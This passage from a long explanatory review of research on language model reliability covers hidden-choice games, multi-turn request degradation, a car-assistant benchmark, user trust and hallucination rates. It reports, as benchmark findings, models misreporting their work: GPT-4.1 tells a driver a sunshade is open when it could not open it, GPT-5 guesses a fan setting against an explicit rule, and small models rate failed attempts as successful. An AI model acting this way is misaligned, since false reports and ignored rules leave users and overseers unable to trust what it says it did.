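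Nobody can look inside the model to see whether it has chosen a number, but the answers have to add up. If a player always picks a number and answers honestly, the chance of a "yes" to 4 is the chance that they picked 4. They must have picked exactly one of the ten numbers, so

P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1

Seven of the 17 models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, had a total of 0 because they answered "no" to every number in every conversation. The reasoning models o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 had totals of 0.03 and 0.64. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o came close to the right total with 1.085, but this was a coincidence, since its total was 2.18 when it had to choose from three numbers and 0.08 when it had to choose from 20. Huang and colleagues suggest that models estimate how likely a guess is to be right, and say "no" because most guesses are wrong.

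The reply "I've thought of an integer" contains no number, so the model has none to look up in the text on the next turn. It can still access its internal calculations for the earlier text, which could in principle encode a choice, but these totals provide no evidence of one. A reasoning model can choose a number in its reasoning text, but this only helps if the harness keeps that text for the next turn, and the original harness for the ARC games did not.

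In a second, longer experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions about it, such as whether it was heavier than a cat. After each answer, Huang and colleagues checked whether any of 60 objects still fitted all the model's answers so far. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself in all 200 games, after 41 questions on average. GPT-4o avoided contradicting itself in 13.5% of its games.

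Huang and colleagues attribute the contradictions to the model having no hidden object in mind, but another of their results suggests that this is only part of the problem. When they told GPT-4o at every step which object it should have in mind and gave it the correct rankings by weight, size and so on, it still contradicted itself in 72.5% of games. An error rate of about 0.5% per question would produce this over 250 questions, so much of the failure may come from occasional errors adding up, as in the Tower of Hanoi. The number game is better evidence that the model makes no hidden choice, because it takes only one question.

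This limit affects a few practical uses, such as quizzes and role-play, and software can easily fix it. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) argues that models need a private working memory, where they can write things the user doesn't see. In an example from the paper, a model writes in its reasoning that there is "no permanent record of the chosen word". *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (2026) proposes a procedure called commit-score-reveal for Bulls and Cows, a game in which one player guesses the digits of another's secret number. The system fixes the number first, scores each guess against it and reveals it at the end. A person could also change the number halfway through, and human players do without this procedure only because their opponents trust them.

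### Human-like mistakes

When models did say "yes" in the number game, they said it most often to the number seven. The August version of GPT-4o said "yes" in 60.5% of conversations about seven and in none about one. People also favour seven when asked to pick a number, so the models probably learned the preference from human text.

Models also make some well-known human errors of memory and judgement. After studying words such as "bed", "rest" and "dream", people often wrongly remember having seen "sleep". People accepted 76.5% of such related words in the human data that Hou and colleagues used, while the 54 models accepted 45.1%. Most of this gap disappeared among the 21 models that could reliably tell studied words from new ones. People and models were also both overconfident, models more so. On two-choice questions, people were right 72.2% of the time with an average confidence of 79.3%,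 while models were right 65.9% of the time with an average confidence of 85.9%.

Models can also pick up people's reasoning errors. Itzhak and colleagues, cited in *CogBattery*, found that training models to follow instructions strengthened several human-like biases, including belief bias, the tendency to accept a bad argument because its conclusion sounds true. For example, many people accept the argument that all flowers need water, roses need water, and therefore roses are flowers. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, as replacing "roses" with "dogs" shows.

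The same mistake can have different causes, though. A person who wrongly remembers "sleep" can no longer see the list, but the models could, so their mistake can't be due to the list fading from memory. The cause may be that "sleep" is strongly associated with the listed words for both people and models. Looking at the list again would correct most people, but it may not correct the models, which were wrong with the list in view.

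### Limits that models lack, share or have alone

Some human limits do not apply to models. A model's ten-thousandth answer of the day is as good as its first, as long as each starts with a fresh context window. If a company trains a model to do something new, every copy of that model can do it, while each person has to learn it separately.

Other human limits apply to models in a different form. People forget gradually and tend to keep the gist. A model has the exact wording of everything in its context window but loses whatever the harness drops, unless the information is also in its weights. The window can hold thousands of items, but similar items can interfere with one another long before it is full.

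| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| **Models lack the limit** | | |
| Fatigue | Control of attention gets worse | No fatigue, though accuracy can fall as one conversation gets longer |
| Sharing knowledge | Only through language and teaching | A company can copy the weights |
| **Models have it in altered form** | | |
| Amount held at once | About four items | The whole context window, with less accuracy when items compete |
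| Forgetting | Gradual | None inside the window, complete outside it |
| Outdated values | Errors level off | Errors kept rising in the models of 2025 |
| Misleading words (Stroop) | Slower but accurate, even on long lists | Accurate on short lists; the models tested failed on long ones |
| **The limit is mainly the models' own** | | |
| Keeping an unspoken choice | Easy | Unreliable without private notes |
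| Lasting learning from a conversation | Normal | Only through saved notes or further training |

The difference in the last row probably affects users most. A new colleague will usually remember a correction the next day, but a model may well repeat the mistake in a new conversation.

Memory systems partly make up for this limitation, generally by saving notes about a user and putting the relevant ones into the context window of later conversations. OpenAI announced one for ChatGPT in February 2024. This approach works well for facts, such as a user's job or dietary needs. It is less like the way people learn through practice, because the model has to read the note and apply it correctly each time, and it can fail to follow an instruction in a note just as it can fail to follow one in its prompt.

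Saved notes can also go out of date. If one note lists a user's home as Leeds and a later one lists it as Cardiff, the model faces a small version of Wang and Sun's test every time the user asks about the weather. Software can avoid the problem by replacing the old note, but it first has to detect that the two notes are about the same thing. That is simple for an address and much harder for a change of mind about a project.

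## Handling a request that arrives in pieces

People often explain what they want over several messages. Someone planning a holiday might ask for an itinerary, mention the budget later, and only then add that one of the travellers uses a wheelchair. All of these messages are in the model's context window, but the model still has to combine them. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, found that models did much worse when a request was spread over several messages than when the same request was given in one.

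People often make incomplete requests. In an experiment that Laban and colleagues cite, people who had to pass on a complete instruction through a chat window included every detail only 34% of the time.

### How the requests were split

Laban and colleagues took 600 requests from existing benchmarks and split each one into pieces. One was a school arithmetic problem about Jay, who wants 60 snowballs. He can make 20 an hour but loses 2 every 15 minutes to melting, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the split version, the user first asks only how long Jay needs to get ready for the snowball fight. In later messages, the user adds that Jay is fighting his sister, how fast he works, how many snowballs he wants and, finally, that some of them melt.

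The requests covered six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling other programs, school arithmetic, captioning a table and summarising about 20 documents. In most tasks, GPT-4o-mini played the user. It had the whole request but revealed at most one piece per message, choosing one that suited the conversation, so a tested model could get a missing piece by asking a good question. The conversation ended when the tested model gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out. Nobody told the tested models that more information was coming.

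Splitting a request also changes its wording, which could lower scores by itself. To check this, Laban and colleagues gave the models all the pieces as a list in one message. Scores averaged 95.1% of those for the original requests, so the new wording explains little of the drop.

The scoring favoured the split version, as Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) point out in the conference version of the paper. A model could try an answer after every message, and only its best answer counted.

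### How far scores fell

The study tested 15 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ran each request ten times in each format. Every model did worse on every task when the request arrived in pieces. The average drop was 39%, which means that scores fell to about 61% of their original level, not that they fell by 39 points. GPT-4.1's scores, out of 100, are typical:

| Task | Original request | List of pieces in one message | One piece per message |
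|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calls to other programs | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| School arithmetic | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Stronger models lost about as much as weaker ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 35.5% and Llama 3.1 8B lost 37.5%. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, had similar losses.

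People rarely spread a request over five or six very short messages, so Laban and colleagues also split 31 requests into two to eight pieces and tested them on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Two pieces were enough to cause the problem, and adding more made little difference.

The number of messages alone does not cause the drop. When the user asked for an English translation of a German document and sent it two sentences at a time, neither model did noticeably worse than with the whole document. A translator can handle each pair of sentences separately, but learning that Jay's snowballs melt changes the entire answer.

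The study has no human baseline, so its results compare each model only with itself and don't show how much worse people would do when a request arrives in pieces. Most adults could probably still get the five-hour answer to the problem about Jay from separate messages, but few untrained people could write the database queries, even if the request came all at once.

### Lost ability or lost consistency

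A lower average could mean that models can no longer do some of the requests, or that they do them less consistently. To separate the two, Laban and colleagues looked at how the scores for each request varied over its ten runs. They defined two measures:

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude is roughly how well a model does on a good run, and unreliability is the gap between a good run and a bad one. When requests arrived in pieces, aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%, leaving about 50 points between a good and a bad run of the same request. Laban and colleagues conclude that models mainly become less consistent.

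That conclusion depends partly on how the measures work. In four of the six tasks, each answer scores either 100 for right or 0 for wrong. With ten runs, two successes put the 90th percentile at 100, and two failures put the 10th percentile at 0. A model therefore gets the same aptitude and unreliability scores on a request whether it succeeds eight times out of ten or only twice. The small loss of aptitude shows that models could still do most of the requests occasionally, but someone who asks once can't rely on getting a right answer.

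### An early guess that spoils the answer

In one of the conversations, Llama 3.1 8B had to calculate a total number of calories from a request split into six pieces. The correct answer was 85,000. The model responded to the first message by describing four pastries that turned out to be irrelevant. It interpreted the user's later facts correctly, but by the fourth turn it was also updating details it had assumed. Its final answer was a figure for the mini blueberry muffins alone instead of the total.

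Larger models also did worse after an early guess. In arithmetic and Python, models that gave their first complete answer in the first fifth of the conversation scored 30.9 on average, compared with 64.4 for those that waited until the last fifth. Laban and colleagues did not make the models wait, so some of this difference may come from the kinds of request that prompt an early answer. But answering early gives a model more attempts, which should have raised its score.

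Models also tend to patch an old answer when they should start again. Correct programs written over several messages were 27% longer on average than correct programs written from the full request. On MultiChallenge, Scale AI's test of long conversations, models also had more trouble editing their own earlier answers than following instructions or recalling information. Gemini 3 Pro had the best score, 65.67.

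A model could ask a question instead of guessing, but on database queries and calls to other programs, models usually attempted an answer straight after the first message. Laban and colleagues cite a study of chat logs in which Shaikh and colleagues found that people were 15 times more likely than models to ask a follow-up question.

### Repeating the request and starting again

Repeating what the user has said only partly fixes the problem. When Laban and colleagues added a final message to the split conversations that restated everything, GPT-4o's average over four tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, still well below the 90.9 it scored when it received the pieces as a list at the start. The final message contained practically the same information as that list, so the remaining gap of about 14 points probably comes from the earlier conversation, including the model's own wrong answers. Sinha and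 colleagues also found that wrong answers in the context led to more errors in running sums.

In a real conversation, nobody knows in advance which message will be the last. A more realistic version repeated all the earlier pieces in every message, but this raised GPT-4o's score only to 65.3.

Making the model less random did not help much with split requests either. Temperature controls how often the model picks a less probable token, and at zero it should always pick the most probable one. Setting it to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 when the request came in a single message, but only from 41.0 to 29.7 when the request was split, even with the simulated user's temperature also at zero. Tiny rounding differences in the hardware can still occasionally change a token, and the effect can grow over several messages.

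When a conversation goes wrong, Laban and colleagues therefore advise asking the model to consolidate everything the user has told it, then pasting the result into a new conversation. Their evidence is that models scored high when given the pieces as a list, but those pieces came from the original request, not from a model's summary. A summary written by a model that has already gone wrong could include its own wrong assumptions, so it is worth reading before pasting.

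Later work suggests that the models have the ability but don't use it. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the drop to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, and report a method that reduces it. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained models to bring their answers to requests given in pieces closer to their own answers to the same requests given in one message. Models with 3 to 14 billion weights then reached 92–100% of their single-message performance. No stronger model supplied the answers, so the models must already have been able to produce most of them.

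Commercial models had improved only a little by early 2026. Laban repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, and The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the drop had shrunk from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks. The Decoder describes the 33% figure as a comparison with the list of pieces. The original drop would have been about 36% by that measure, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. There appear to be no published results for the models of autumn 2026.

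### An assistant that controls a car

A user can ignore a wrong guess in a chat, but an assistant that operates a car may act on its guess before the driver can correct it. *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026), from BMW and the University of Augsburg, tested models in this role. It connected each model to a simulated car with 58 tools for tasks such as setting the temperature, planning a route or sending an email. The model also had to obey 19 rules, such as checking the weather before opening the sunroof. Another language model played the driver.

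The benchmark has 240 tasks. In 100 of them, the request is clear and possible, and the assistant has to leave the car in the right state without breaking a rule. A wrong action counts as a failure even if the assistant corrects it later, because a window that opens unexpectedly could distract the driver.

Another 90 requests are impossible because the researchers removed a tool, one of its settings or information that the task requires. To succeed, the assistant has to admit that it can't do what the driver wants.

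The remaining 50 requests are unclear. The assistant first has to look for the answer itself, for example in the driver's saved preferences, and should ask only if more than one option is left. It fails if it acts too early and gets the wrong result, or if it asks about something it could have looked up, so a model can't get a good score by asking about everything.

In one failed dialogue, the driver asked GPT-5 to turn on the fan without saying how strong it should be. GPT-5 correctly looked up the driver's preferences and found none. The rules required it to ask in that case rather than guess, but it set the fan to level 1 and reported that the fan was on.

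Many drivers would be happy with that, and some would find a question more annoying than a weak fan. The example is better evidence that GPT-5 ignored an explicit instruction than that it lacked common sense. GPT-4.1's response to a driver who wanted the sunroof half open is harder to excuse. The sunshade has to be open first, but the researchers had removed the tool for opening it. GPT-4.1 opened the sunroof and told the driver that the sunshade was now fully open.

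### Succeeding every time

A driver needs an assistant that works every time, so Kirmayr and colleagues ran each task several times and reported both pass^k, the share of tasks a model solves in all k attempts, and pass@k, the share it solves in at least one. If a model solves a task in only one of three attempts, the task counts towards pass@3 but not pass^3.

If a model has the same chance p of solving a task on every attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probabilities for that task are

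P(all k succeed) = p<sup>k</sup>

P(at least one succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

If an assistant sets up the morning commute correctly 90% of the time, it has a 0.9<sup>8</sup>, or about 43%, chance of doing so eight mornings in a row, and a more than 99.9999% chance of doing so at least once in those eight mornings. The formula for repeated success is the same as for error-free moves in the Tower of Hanoi, but each attempt here is a complete task rather than a single move.

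The 43% figure applies to a single task, and we can't calculate pass^8 from an average over many tasks. An assistant that does each of ten tasks correctly 90% of the time has a pass^8 of 43%. An assistant that always succeeds at nine of the tasks and always fails the tenth has the same average but a pass^8 of 90%. So we need repeated results for each task, like Opper's ten runs of the car wash question.

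The table gives CAR-bench results for four of the models, with pass^3 first and pass@3 second.

| Model | Clear requests | Impossible requests | Unclear requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% / 93% | 48% / 71% | 46% / 68% |
| GPT-5 | 66% / 88% | 60% / 82% | 36% / 68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61% / 85% | 57% / 81% | 42% / 70% |
| GPT-4.1 | 57% / 69% | 31% / 45% | 22% / 46% |

GPT-5 solved 18 of the 50 tasks with unclear requests every time, 16 only sometimes and 16 never. The tasks it solved only sometimes are the awkward ones for a driver, who may have seen the assistant get the same request right the day before.

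Kirmayr and colleagues read failed dialogues to find the causes. GPT-5 had acted before gathering the necessary information in about 80% of the clear tasks it repeatedly failed and 90% of the unclear ones. It checked the weather before opening the sunroof in some attempts but not others, so it was evidently able to follow that rule. Models that produced reasoning text made fewer logical errors and invented fewer results, but they still acted too early.

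The simulated driver caused some of the failures. In five rounds of tests with GPT-5, the simulated driver's mistakes alone lowered pass^5 by 6 to 9 percentage points, depending on the kind of task. Pass^5 is especially sensitive to these mistakes because it requires success on every attempt, so one mistake makes the whole set count as a failure. Kirmayr and colleagues did not test people in the assistant's role, and the models in the study are all older than those of autumn 2026.

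### Whether reliability keeps up with ability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, found that reliability improved only slightly as models became more capable. They tested 15 models released over two years on two benchmarks for AI agents. They measured whether an agent gets the same result each time, copes with changes such as a reworded instruction, and states confidence that matches its success. Accuracy rose considerably faster than the overall reliability score.

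Their measure of consistent results differs from pass^k. They calculate each task's success rate p over repeated attempts and take the average over all tasks:

consistency = average of (2p − 1)²

A task that an agent always solves or never solves scores 1, and one that it solves half the time scores 0. Of the two imaginary assistants that average 90%, the one that is equally likely to solve every task scores 0.64, and the one that always fails one task and always solves the rest scores 1. Pass^k depends on both accuracy and consistency, while this formula measures only consistency.

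The formula can lower a model's score for a change that most users would call an improvement. If a model goes from never solving a hard task to solving it half the time, its score on that task falls from 1 to 0. Some of the lag that Rabanser and colleagues found may therefore come from models that have only begun to solve harder tasks. Their overall score also depends on whether an agent takes the same steps and uses the same amount of money and time on each attempt. An auditor may care about the steps, but someone who only wants the right result probably doesn't.

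### What users report

Tests with simulated users can't measure how often real people end up dissatisfied. For *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that lets people submit a ChatGPT conversation along with what they wanted and how it went. In a two-week trial, 26 college students submitted 206 reports. The researchers could analyse 194 of them, from 25 students.

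A conversation counted as a failure only if the student's comment or rating indicated that the goal was not met. By that standard 23.1% failed, although the average rating was 4.19 out of 5. The most common problem, in 15 of the 45 failures, was that the model misunderstood the request or answered a different question. In another 10, repeated attempts to fix an answer failed. One student complained that the model kept producing entirely new commands "instead of just tweaking the old ones".

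Conversations in which the student sent a follow-up message failed 30.0% of the time, compared with 12.0% of those with a single message. This difference resembles the drop that Laban and colleagues found, but bad answers may have led to the follow-ups, since a student who gets a good answer can stop after one message. Ojewale and colleagues therefore treat a long conversation as a sign of difficulty and don't claim that its length caused the failure.

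The sample is also small, and the students chose which conversations to submit, so 23.1% is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT fails its users. Only 7 of the 45 failures were factual errors, but students couldn't report errors they didn't notice. One student sent 16 follow-up messages, rated the conversation 4 out of 5, and noted that the answers were wrong about 10% of the time. Without that note, the researchers would have had no reason to doubt that the conversation had succeeded.

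## Predicting where a model will fail

A user who knows that about 10% of a model's answers are wrong still doesn't know which ones to check. A failure that people can foresee does much less harm, because they can do the task another way. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, give the example of addition. Early language models failed at sums as simple as 20 + 183, so nobody used them to add numbers. Later models could add numbers of 50 digits or more, which made it tempting to use them as calculators. It then began to matter that a model could get "Add 3913 and 92" wrong.

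People find these failures hard to predict because they are used to judging other people, whose abilities tend to be correlated. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI system's abilities to be highly correlated too, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that researchers may make the same mistake when a model's answers resemble people's, and expect its performance to carry over to related tasks as a person's would.

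### What people infer from one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, used a survey to measure how seeing a model's answer to one question changes people's expectations about another. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The survey did not name the model. It covered 79 benchmark tasks in subjects from law to arithmetic and produced 18,972 examples.

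For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants did not change their estimate, so Vafa and colleagues used an algorithm to find pairs where they would. According to a statistical model of the survey data, people had a 46% chance of changing their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. For example, a right answer to a basic question about colours would probably not affect what people expected on a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer might.

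This is a sensible way to judge a person, but it misled people about Llama-2 70B. On one question, the model correctly worked out which position a football player held after several swaps. Participants who saw this answer became more confident that the model would solve another problem with almost the same wording, but it got that one wrong.

A model that can do strictly more than another can therefore be worse to rely on. In an example from the paper, one model can do only arithmetic, while a stronger one can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user with ten questions of each kind correctly trusts the weaker model with arithmetic only and gets ten right answers. The same user trusts the stronger model with all 30 and gets 20 right answers and ten wrong ones. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, the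 user is better off with the weaker model.

To find out whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's expectations matched eight models' answers. The score for one question is

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, b is how likely people think it is to be right, and α is the weight of a wrong answer. With α = 1, the score suits a user who relies on a model whenever it seems more than 50% likely to be right, and α = 99 raises that threshold to 99%. The researchers averaged the scores and divided by the highest possible average, so 1 is a perfect match.

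| Model | User wants to be 50% sure | 90% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models for the least cautious user and worst for the most cautious one. Vafa and colleagues conclude that people can become overconfident in more capable models, which then do worse where mistakes have serious consequences.

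The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. The best and worst models in the last column differ by only 0.013, and the scores come from a sample of 500 pairs of questions, so the order may well be due to chance. The expectations also came from the statistical model, not directly from people. With α = 99, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong, and the division cancels most of the credit for getting fewer of them wrong. The column does show that people would have given both GPT-4 and the much weaker Alpaca a little over a 60% chance of being right on the questions each got wrong. People had little idea where either model would fail, though GPT-4 failed less often.

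### How people react to strange errors

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people lose more trust in a tool that fails at something simple, using 577 American adults. Each participant watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

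More errors led to lower bids, which averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. The complexity of the diagrams the tool got wrong had little effect. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 after errors on complex ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that people care more about knowing what a tool can do than about whether its abilities match their expectations. People rely on a calculator without hesitation, though it is nothing like a person, because they know what it can do. In the experiment, the diagrams appeared in order of difficulty and participants saw a summary of the results, so even the strange pattern was easy to learn. Chatbot users get no such summary, and they see errors in no particular order, if they notice them at all. The experiment suggests that people tolerate strange errors when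 they can see the pattern, but it doesn't show how they react when they can't.

In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), people penalised strange errors only a little more than ordinary ones. They rated a system meant to spot anyone near railway tracks. Ratings fell by about 30 points when the system missed a person who was barely visible, and by about 12 more when the person was easy to see.

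Losing trust has drawbacks too. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites experiments in which people avoided a forecasting algorithm after watching it make forecasts, even when they had also seen it do better than a human forecaster.

### Errors at every level of difficulty

In a *Nature* study, Zhou and colleagues asked whether there is any level of difficulty at which models can be trusted completely. They tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, from OpenAI's GPT family, Meta's LLaMA and the open research project BLOOM. The models added numbers, solved anagrams, answered questions about cities and science, and reformatted information such as timetables, with 15 wordings for each kind of task.

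The researchers rated each question's difficulty from 0 to 100, based on what percentage of people others would expect to get it wrong. For most tasks, they estimated this from a simple property of the question, such as the number of letters in an anagram.

Models did worse on questions that people considered harder, so a person's sense of difficulty is a useful guide on average. But models still made errors on easy questions. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear improvement on easy ones. No LLaMA model got 60% right even at the lowest difficulty. The one clear exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

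However, the easiest questions in a set were not always easy. Unscrambling "efe" has a difficulty of 18, but the easiest of the paper's three example questions about cities, naming the largest city within 27 kilometres of Toronto, has a difficulty of 92. Most people can't answer a question like that, so a model that gets it wrong has not failed at an easy task. The anagrams are better evidence that models fail at easy tasks, because people find the short ones easy.

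The study also separated wrong answers from replies that avoided the question, and calculated how often a model that wasn't right was wrong instead of avoidant:

wrong / (wrong + avoided)

This share was much higher for models that companies had trained to follow instructions, and GPT-4 almost never avoided a question. Many of the early models' replies were text that didn't answer the question, so these models were not being cautious. But such a reply is obviously useless, while a plausible wrong answer can fool the user. Models got hard questions wrong more often than easy ones, but did not avoid them much more often.

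In a second experiment, people judged whether a model's answers were right. They often accepted wrong ones, even on questions they could recognise as hard. Such mistakes were rare only for easy additions and for many of the anagrams, where checking takes little effort. Most participants were not experts, so a chemist would presumably catch more errors in chemistry. But people often ask a model about a subject because they don't know it well.

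### Evidence from newer models

These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models in the Nature study did not write long reasoning text or use tools, both of which help a lot with addition and anagrams. Nobody seems to have repeated either study in full on models from 2025 or 2026, though several studies have tested parts of the same claims.

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) re-examined simple benchmarks on which models already scored close to 100%. On most of them, more than half of the remaining errors came from bad questions or wrong answer keys, so the scores had understated the models' accuracy. After the researchers removed these faults, almost every leading model still made genuine mistakes on almost every benchmark. Errors on simple questions had become much rarer, but users still had no set of tasks on which they could safely leave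 a model's answers unchecked.

A model's success on one request is also weak evidence that it will succeed on slightly different versions. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) tested this with a stricter score based on small variations of an instruction. On instructions about the number of words in an answer, GPT-5 stayed dependable, scoring 96% on the ordinary measure and 88% on the stricter one, but the smaller Qwen3-32B fell from 83.1% to 40.0%.

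A model can succeed at a task once and fail at the same task the next time. In *Beyond accuracy*, twelve models each did the same medical assessment task three times, and several that made no mistakes on one run failed completely on another. Users also can't learn from experience with a model unless that model is the one answering, and Husk could not tell whether it was in voice mode.

### Guessing instead of declining

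A model whose errors are hard to predict would still be safe to use if it flagged them. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of whether models decline to answer factual questions they would otherwise get wrong. The test, from Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. A model gains a point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer and gets nothing if it declines to answer. When the test came out, only three models scored above zero, meaning they gave more right answers than wrong ones. GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest.

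The company calls this second figure the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

This is the same ratio as in the Nature study, except in how it treats partly right answers. It measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer, not how many of its answers are wrong. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort. Astra's accuracy did not fall, so it had not simply become more reluctant to answer.

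In October the company removed questions that had become too easy, so later scores are not comparable with these. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.2 first on the new version, with 79% right answers and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right, was therefore about 57% (12 out of 21). Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, had the lowest rate, 4%.

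The model that knew the most still guessed on more than half of the questions it couldn't answer. Users mostly see the answers a model gives, and about 87% of Fable 5.2's were right (79 of 91). Suppose another model knows only half of the answers but guesses on just 4% of the questions it can't answer. Out of 100 questions, it would give 50 right answers and two wrong ones, and decline or only partly answer the other 48. About 96% of its full answers would be right, which is better for someone who can't check them, but that person would go without a full answer much more often.

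A model can also have a low rate because it answers few questions. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, 8%, but it is too small to store many of these facts and presumably declines most of the questions.

The test covers gaps in knowledge, where a model can at least learn that it is more likely to get obscure facts wrong. It is little help in predicting the earlier failures, such as miscounting the letters in "seventeen" or telling someone to walk to the car wash. In those cases the model doesn't lack a fact, and nothing about the question suggests that it should decline to answer.

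### Forecasts before a task

A warning that an agent will fail at a longer job is most useful before the agent starts, because the user can then give the job to a stronger model or a person. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) tested whether models can give this warning, using two sets of tasks in which a model types commands into a computer, for example to repair software or process data. Before each task, the model read the description and estimated the probability that it would succeed. They averaged five estimates per task and compared the average with the results of up to 32 attempts.

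The study covered GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, and two models small enough to run on a personal computer. All three were overconfident. The table gives each model's actual success rate and how many percentage points higher its forecasts were on average.

| Model | TBLite: success | Forecast too high by | Terminal-Bench 2.1: success | Forecast too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 | 62.3% | 15 |
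| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 | 31.5% | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 | 21.6% | 41 |

The models' forecasts were lower for Terminal-Bench 2.1, which is harder, but still too high. On one of its tasks, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts, close to its forecast, but Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32.

An average doesn't show how accurate the individual forecasts are, so Suvarna and colleagues also used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), where lower is better. GLM-5.2 scored 0.21 on TBLite, while the small models scored between 0.30 and 0.40. GLM-5.2's score is still slightly worse than the 0.20 or so that someone would have got by ignoring the task descriptions and forecasting 72.8% every time (0.728 × 0.272). Its forecasts may still help to tell easier tasks from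 harder ones, but a user would first have to correct them for overconfidence.

Models were somewhat better at judging finished work. Suvarna and colleagues gave each model 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at every TBLite task and had it pick the one most likely to have succeeded. Random picks would succeed 42.0% of the time. A perfect judge's picks would succeed 85.0% of the time, because some tasks had no successful attempts. GLM-5.2's picks succeeded 64.6% of the time, about halfway between random and perfect judging. Qwen3.5-9B, judging its own attempts, reached 54.2%. On one Terminal-Bench task, it rated 31 of its 32 attempts as successful when only one was.

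GLM-5.2 was the only large model in the study, so we don't know whether the leading commercial models make better forecasts. The models also had to estimate without looking at the files or trying a command. That would be hard for a programmer too, though the study didn't include any programmers for comparison.

### Predicting success from what a question demands

A separate program can also predict a model's failures from its past results. Lexin Zhou, who led the Nature study, led the team that built one, described in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025). The team objects to average scores because an average gives the same forecast for every question. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition, but that does not help anyone guess which problems it will get wrong.

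The method rates what each question demands on 18 scales. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning or finding the relevant information, and five cover fields of knowledge. The last two cover sources of difficulty seen in earlier cases. *Atypicality* is how unlikely a question is to have appeared in books or on the internet, which mattered for the rare ciphers. *Volume* reflects how long a competent person would need to answer, so ten simple sums have a higher volume than one. The method also rates, separately from these scales, how hard the answer is to guess.

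Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more, with a written description and examples for every level. GPT-4o used these descriptions to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings agreed closely with those of five people.

The researchers then gave the questions to 15 models. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success, provided the question demands no more than that level on any other scale. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. A model with an ability of 2 in logical reasoning will probably fail a question that demands level 4, however much it knows about the subject. To make their forecasts, the researchers trained a statistical program on each model's results, using all the ratings at once.

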